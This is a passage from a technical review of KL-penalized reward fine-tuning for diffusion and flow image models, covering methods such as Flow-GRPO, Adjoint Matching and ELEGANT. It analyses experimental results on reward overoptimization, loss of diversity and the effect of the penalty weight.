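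Their algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step it repeatedly recomputes the control from the gradient of the next value function, and the error shrinks by a constant factor with each repetition. Faster convergence requires a larger $\beta_t$, which means a target closer to the reference model. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for diffusion fine-tuning. The guarantee assumes a known, smooth reward. The constants $L_t$ also accumulate recursively from the last step to the first, so the required $\beta_t$ may be much larger than developers would want.

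### Diffusion Controller

*Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu et al., 2026) returns to Todorov's formulation. Earlier RL methods treated the next array as an action, although it is also the next state. *Diffusion Controller* drops the separate action, and its controller directly reweights the reference model's transition probabilities, including the distribution of the starting noise. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum therefore has no initial value function bias.

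The framework also allows other $f$-divergences as penalties. An $f$-divergence is the average of a convex function of the probability ratio, and KL and $\chi^2$ are both examples. By the chain rule, penalizing KL at every step is equivalent to penalizing it once over the whole trajectory. Other $f$-divergences generally have no such rule, so the two problems have different optima.

The reweighted transitions are hard to sample from unless the steps are very short. Yang and colleagues therefore train an ordinary diffusion model to match the final distribution. They apply the usual denoising loss to the reference model's outputs and weight each output. For KL the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, and the minimizer is the network for the tilted distribution. For the other divergences they consider, the weight grows as a power of the reward, and minimizing the loss solves the whole-trajectory problem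 rather than the step-by-step one. These are importance weights, so a few outputs dominate the loss when $\beta$ is small.

Because reweighting the reference transitions adds a correction to the reference score, the method can leave the original network frozen and train a small side network to supply the correction. The side network needs only the original network's prediction at each step, so the method works even when the model's owner doesn't release the weights.

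### Deterministic samplers

Path KL cannot serve as a penalty when the sampler has no noise. Two deterministic samplers with different velocities follow different trajectories from the same start, so the path KL between them is infinite however small the difference. Adjoint Matching avoids this problem by adding noise for training and removing it afterward. Two papers from 2026 instead replace the path KL penalty.

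Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, add a control directly to the velocity, $\dot X_t = v_{\text{ref}} + u$, and penalize an increasing function of its length. They solve the lean adjoint equation along the deterministic trajectory, starting from $\tilde a(1) = -\nabla r(X_1)$. For the penalty $\|u\|^p/(p\lambda)$, the control is fitted to

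$$u = -\lambda^{\frac{1}{p-1}}\,\|\tilde a\|^{\frac{2-p}{p-1}}\,\tilde a.$$

With $p=2$, the control is proportional to the adjoint. With $p=4$, the control's length grows as the cube root of the adjoint's length, so an adjoint eight times as long only doubles the control. This spreads the control more evenly over time. Guo and colleagues say that the result is not the tilted distribution. In exchange, training avoids the extreme early noise of the memoryless schedule.

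They also control only the last few sampling steps, where they find most of the reward signal. On the 4-billion-parameter image model FLUX.2-Klein, this reduced the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds. They support this choice theoretically with a one-dimensional Gaussian model in which the control is strongest at $t = s^2/(1+s^2)$, where $s$ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the data's. This is late in sampling only if the noise is much more spread out than the data. At $s=1$, the control peaks halfway through.

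Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, give the quadratic version an interpretation through optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. The cost $c(x,y)$ of moving a start $x$ to an output $y$ is the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12\int\|u\|^2dt$ over all routes between them. The optimal model sends each start to the output that maximizes

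$$\lambda\,r(y) - c(x,y).$$

Deterministic control with a quadratic penalty on the drift change is provably a small-noise limit of the KL-regularized stochastic control problem. In the stochastic problem, a drift change $\delta$ reduces the objective by $\beta\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per unit of time, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $\sigma$ is the noise level. If $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2$, this reduction stays finite as the noise vanishes, and the exponential average in the value function becomes a maximum.

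KL control changes how often outputs occur, whereas transport moves individual outputs. Suppose half of the reference model's images fall in a cluster with reward 0 and half in a distant cluster with reward 1, and the reward is constant in and around each cluster. At $\beta=0.5$, tilting raises the share of the better cluster from 50% to 88%. Under the transport penalty, no image moves if $\lambda$ is smaller than the transport cost between the clusters.

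As a result, the earlier explanation of overoptimization doesn't apply here. It assumed that the average quality at each proxy score stays fixed, but Mammadov and colleagues show that transport can change the mixture of outputs at a given score. Transport can also produce outputs that have zero probability under the reference model, which a KL penalty rules out. A slightly distorted image with an inflated proxy score has a small transport cost if it is close to an ordinary image, even if the reference model would never generate it.

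## What diffusion fine-tuning experiments show

Overoptimization in image models is often visible at a glance. A model trained to render legible text may produce noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. One trained on a learned preference score may produce every picture in the same style, or nearly the same picture from every starting noise.

Measuring the effect is harder because image experiments seldom have a gold reward. Researchers instead track the reward they train on, other scores not used in training, and the diversity of the images generated for a single prompt. The held-out scores are imperfect evidence because several come from models fitted to similar human choices, so they can have the same errors as the trained reward. Researchers usually measure diversity as the average distance between images in the feature space of a vision network.

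### Training with and without the penalty

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty by removing it. They used GRPO to fine-tune the flow model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three separate tasks. In GenEval, an object detector checks whether an image has the right objects, counts, colors and positions. In text rendering, text-recognition software compares the words in the image with the words in the prompt. In the third task, the reward is PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people prefer. In the runs with the penalty, its coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 for the first two tasks and 0.01 for the third.

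They then scored the models' images for DrawBench, a separate and varied set of prompts. The Aesthetic Score rates visual appeal, and DeQA rates how free an image is of distortion and damaged texture. ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward predict human preference. Higher scores are better on all five.

| | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
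| Before RL | (see below) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

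Before RL, the model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text rendering and 21.72 on the PickScore task. The GenEval runs with and without the KL penalty both reached 0.95, but without the penalty every other measure fell below its starting value. With the penalty, the three preference scores rose, and only the Aesthetic Score and DeQA fell slightly. The text rendering runs show the same pattern with smaller losses.

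Judging by the exact solution, this damage probably came from divergence that did not raise the task score. Tilting leaves the relative frequencies of equally scored images unchanged, so at any $\beta$ the fully correct images would look, on average, like the reference model's own fully correct images. Unless those happen to be ugly, no tilted distribution would have such a low DeQA score. Plain reward maximization, however, gives a blurred image with four giraffes the same reward as a sharp one, so the policy can drift toward blur without losing reward. This argument covers one prompt at a time, though, and the DrawBench prompts were not the training prompts, so some of the damage may have spread through the network's shared weights.

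Training with the penalty took longer but reached nearly the same task scores and mostly preserved image quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Gao and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. The two results are compatible if the rewards have different flaws. Gao and colleagues' learned proxies overrated some bad text, so gaining more proxy reward per nat of divergence also added more error. The GenEval detector is fairly accurate about what it checks but measures nothing else, so avoiding divergence that doesn't raise the score is enough to preserve the qualities it doesn't measure.

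Under the PickScore reward, the penalty made little difference to the quality scores, perhaps because they overlap with PickScore. The main loss without the penalty was diversity, as outputs converged on one style and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The log-odds rule predicts this for a learned score with little or no penalty. However, the evidence consists of example images, with no numerical measure of diversity. Even with the penalty, some prompts occasionally showed reward hacking.

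### Reward weight and training length

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared Adjoint Matching with other methods on a text-to-image flow model of their own. The training reward was ImageReward. They measured how well the images matched the text with ClipScore and PickScore, human preference with HPS v2, and diversity with DreamSim features. They repeated each run three times with different sets of training prompts.

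Most of the baselines use the reward's gradient without a KL penalty. DRaFT-1 backpropagates the gradient through only the last sampling step, and DRaFT-40 through all 40. ReFL estimates the finished image from a partly denoised one and raises the reward of that estimate. The DPO baseline uses pairs of images sampled from the model being trained and labeled with the reward model. The figures below are all for images generated with a deterministic sampler.

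| | ImageReward (trained) | ClipScore | PickScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −0.92 | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| DPO | −0.96 | 27.77 | 17.92 | 17.30 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 0.45 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
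| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.0004 | 0.67 | 31.64 | 19.71 | 24.12 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 0.78 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 has by far the highest score on ImageReward, the reward used for training, 0.47 points above Adjoint Matching at the smallest $\beta$. But it is no better on the held-out scores, and it is clearly worse on PickScore and diversity. Two older methods for the same control problem, which differentiate through the whole simulation, improved the reward much less in the same time.

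The paper also tested DRaFT-1 with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect by extrapolating away from the model's prediction without the prompt. At a guidance weight of 1, increasing training from 2,000 to 4,000 iterations raised ImageReward from 1.18 to 1.30 and lowered diversity from 25.1 to 21.5. ClipScore, PickScore and HPS v2 changed by less than their standard errors. This resembles the plateau that Wang, Du and colleagues found in language models.

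After 1,000 iterations, DRaFT-1 had an ImageReward of 0.63 and a diversity of 38.5, close to the values for Adjoint Matching at $\beta = 0.0004$. But its PickScore was lower (18.91 against 19.71), and so was its HPS v2 score (21.9 against 24.1). So stopping the unpenalized method early did not reproduce the penalized result, which agrees with the GenEval experiment. However, the DRaFT-1 scores varied a lot between runs, and Adjoint Matching used more than four times as much computing time.

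Reducing $\beta$ raised the trained reward and lowered diversity, as the theory predicts. Quadrupling the number of training iterations had a larger effect on both than changing $\beta$ by a factor of 12.5. At $\beta = 0.00008$, increasing the iterations from 250 to 1,000 raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.78, PickScore from 19.52 to 19.76 and HPS v2 from 22.9 to 24.5, and lowered diversity from 44.6 to 37.2.

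These models were therefore probably far from their exact optima, so part of what looks like a mild effect of $\beta$ is incomplete training. If ImageReward were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each prompt, the optimum at $\beta = 0.001$ would gain $0.25/0.001 = 250$ points. Real scores have a much narrower range, so the optimum would lie close to the top of it, and its samples would be far less diverse than those of the trained models. The implementation also departs from the theory by ignoring error terms above a threshold. This removes about three quarters of the terms from the first ten sampling steps, whose large gradients interfered with learning the final steps.

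### A task with a known true reward

In one experiment, Uehara and colleagues could check the true reward directly. The outputs are eight-letter DNA sequences, and the true reward is how strongly each sequence binds to a human protein. Laboratory data give this value for every sequence in the set. The researchers trained a diffusion model on all the sequences and a reward model on half of them. They then fine-tuned the diffusion model against the learned reward and looked up the true reward of its outputs. The penalized methods used $\beta = 0.01$.

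| | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No penalty, random number of steps trained | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| No penalty, last fifth of steps trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, the model produced one sequence over and over. Restricting training to part of the sampling process, a common substitute for a penalty, barely helped. ELEGANT, which has a KL penalty and also learns the starting distribution, scored about 1% lower on the learned reward but 0.12 higher on the true reward.

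This is a milder failure than the declines in language models. The pretrained model's sequences averaged about 0.45, so even the collapsed model scored well above its starting point. The table gives only final results, so we can't tell from it whether the true reward peaked earlier in training.

The same task shows how far path KL can exceed marginal KL. In runs at $\beta = 0.005$, the reported divergences were 110 for PPO and 82 for ELEGANT. There are only $4^8 = 65{,}536$ sequences of eight letters, and the pretraining data covered essentially all of them. If the pretrained model produces them about equally often, even a model that always gives the same sequence has a KL divergence from it of only $\log 65{,}536 \approx 11$ nats. Most of the measured divergence must then come from changes in the sampling path, or in numerical details that are lost when the sampler converts its array into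 letters. A KL divergence measured on a diffusion model's trajectories therefore can't be compared directly with one measured on text.

For images, the models were fine-tuned to raise an aesthetic score, with no true reward to check it against. After 12,800 images had been scored, the unpenalized model reached 8.80, ELEGANT reached 8.62 at $\beta = 1$, and PPO reached 5.98 at $\beta = 0.001$. The unpenalized model had stopped producing meaningful pictures by about the tenth epoch, when its score was around 7. PPO scored far lower than ELEGANT even though its penalty was 1,000 times weaker, so the comparison mostly reflects how fast the two algorithms learn. ELEGANT, unlike PPO, uses the reward's gradient.

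### Penalties that treat images or steps differently

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue against penalizing every image equally. If the proxy ranks two images correctly, shifting probability toward the better one does no harm, and a penalty only slows learning. They also point out that the penalty can dominate the loss as the policy improves, the problem that led NVIDIA to reset the reference model in its language-model training.

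He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to the images whose rewards look least reliable, about 10% of each batch. To find these images, they give each one a suspicion score, which is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy reward minus the average share it beats on two other reward models, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the others scores $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. They also update the reference model periodically and give extra weight to good images that differ from the rest. They report that this method reduced reward hacking and increased diversity without slowing training.

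The three-output example from earlier shows how much a correct gate can help. Suppose that only the exploit incurs the penalty. Setting the derivative of the objective equal for the good output and the exploit gives the exploit a probability of

$$0.0001 \times \exp\Big(\frac{3-1}{\beta} - 1\Big),$$

which is 0.5% at $\beta = 0.4$. The good output gets the remaining 99.5%, for a true reward of 0.99. A uniform penalty never achieves much more than 0.45.

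The calculation also shows that nothing keeps the policy near the reference model among outputs that never incur the penalty, so the optimum puts all of those outputs' probability on whichever of them scores highest. With a fixed gate, the model would collapse onto its highest-scoring unpenalized images, so it needs a separate incentive for diversity. The gate also fails if the other reward models share the proxy's mistake. Once the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward are used to decide which images to penalize, they are no longer independent checks on the result.

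Even a uniform $\beta$ does not restrain every sampling step equally. With time running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, Flow-GRPO adds noise of strength $a\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, with $a = 0.7$. Substituting this into its formula for the KL divergence of a step of length $h$ gives

$$\frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac a2 + \frac1a\Big)^2\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The same change in velocity adds 81 times as much divergence at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.1$, so the penalty is much heavier on late steps. Early steps largely settle an image's layout and late steps settle its detail, so the penalty mainly protects detail. This may be one reason the GenEval runs improved object counts and positions so much with little loss of image quality.

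*GRPO-Guard* (2025) traces some overoptimization to clipping, which behaves differently across the denoising steps. Each step is Gaussian, which suggests how this can happen. If the new policy is $d$ nats from the one that drew the samples, the log of their probability ratio has mean $-d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. If an update gives $d = 0.02$ at $t = 0.9$, the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 30% of samples fall outside a clipping range of 20%. The same velocity change at $t = 0.1$ gives a standard deviation of 0.02, and almost no samples fall outside the range. Clipping would therefore restrain the late steps much more than the early ones. Language models have no equivalent schedule of noise levels, so this cause of overoptimization is specific to diffusion and flow models.

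### When a penalty raises the trained reward

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, leave the image generator frozen and train a second network to adjust its starting noise. Their method, LeNO, is meant for generators that produce an image in a few deterministic steps. Given starting noise $x_0$ and a prompt, the network proposes a correction $\mu$. The method adds $\eta\mu$ and some random noise of strength $\sigma$ to $x_0$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction, then rescales the result to its original length. The penalty is $\beta$ times

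$$\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\mu\|^2,$$

which is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the corrected and original noise distributions.

In a sweep over the penalty weight $\beta$, $\beta = 0.01$ gave a higher reward than either $\beta = 0.1$ or no penalty. A stronger penalty is expected to lower the reward, but the lower reward with no penalty is surprising, because at the exact optimum reducing $\beta$ can't lower the trained reward.

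That rule holds even for a limited network and an inexact penalty. Let $R$ and $P$ be the reward and penalty term of the best network at $\beta$, and $R'$ and $P'$ those of the best network at a larger value $\beta'$. Each network is the best at its own setting, so

$$R - \beta P \ge R' - \beta P', \qquad R' - \beta' P' \ge R - \beta' P.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta'-\beta)(P - P') \ge 0$, so $P \ge P'$, and the first inequality then gives $R \ge R'$. Therefore, neither the looseness of the KL bound nor the size of the network can explain the result.

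Three explanations remain. Training without a penalty may have stopped short of the best network. It may also have optimized a slightly different objective. Kim and colleagues divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group, as GRPO does, so the update does not exactly follow the average reward. The correction may also have fitted the training prompts too closely and transferred poorly to new ones.

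The rescaling step could cause training to stall. A large correction makes the sum of noise and correction longer, so rescaling shrinks the random perturbations that the method learns from. If the correction is as long as $x_0$ and at right angles to it, the perturbations shrink by about 30%. The images in a group then differ less, and their rewards give less information about which direction is better. A small penalty would prevent this by keeping corrections short. A simple test would be to continue the $\beta = 0.01$ run without the penalty. If its training reward then rose above that of the run that never had a penalty, the run without a penalty must have been stuck.

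Penalties have also helped learning in other settings, such as Kaddour's sequence-reversal task. Liu and colleagues found that their online DPO baseline could collapse when $\beta$ was very small. The best $\beta$ in practice therefore depends partly on the optimizer, for both images and text.

### Tests of the starting-noise bias

To look for the initial value function bias, which comes from the starting noise, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image model with constant noise of strength 1 instead of the memoryless schedule, at $\beta = 0.00008$. They sampled each model with the noise it was trained on and got the following scores.

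| Training noise | ImageReward | ClipScore | PickScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 29.18 | 18.66 | 20.75 | 41.3 |
| Memoryless | 0.88 | 30.62 | 19.50 | 24.95 | 34.5 |

(The paper's scores for deterministic sampling after constant-noise training repeat those of the $\beta = 0.001$ run to the last digit, so they are probably a copying error.)

They attribute the difference to the starting-noise bias, but the size of the difference suggests other causes. In the Gaussian example of the previous section, constant noise of strength 1 moves the mean 79% of the intended distance, equivalent to raising $\beta$ by a factor of about 1.3. In the memoryless runs, raising $\beta$ by a factor of 12.5 lowered ImageReward by only 0.33. If the Gaussian example carries over, a loss of 0.87 is far too large to come from the bias alone. Changing the noise also changes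 the images the sampler produces, the divergence that each velocity change adds, and the speed of learning.

The other experiments don't isolate the bias either. Uehara and colleagues include a run without a penalty, but it also lacks the learned starting distribution, and their PPO baseline uses a different algorithm. With infinitely many steps, Flow-GRPO's noise schedule would make the output independent of the start, but training uses only ten steps. In the Gaussian example, if the noise begins at $t = 0.1$, the correlation between start and output is about $0.1^{a^2/2} = 0.57$, and the mean moves about 68% of the intended distance. This is a rough one-dimensional estimate, and an image model could behave quite differently.

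A cleaner test would be to train ELEGANT twice with the same penalty, sampler and number of iterations, learning the starting distribution in only one of the runs. Researchers could also check for the bias before any fine-tuning by generating several images from each starting noise with the reference model and comparing the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ across starts. If the averages hardly differ, there is little bias to correct. At small $\beta$ a few images would dominate each average, so the check is practical only for fairly strong penalties.
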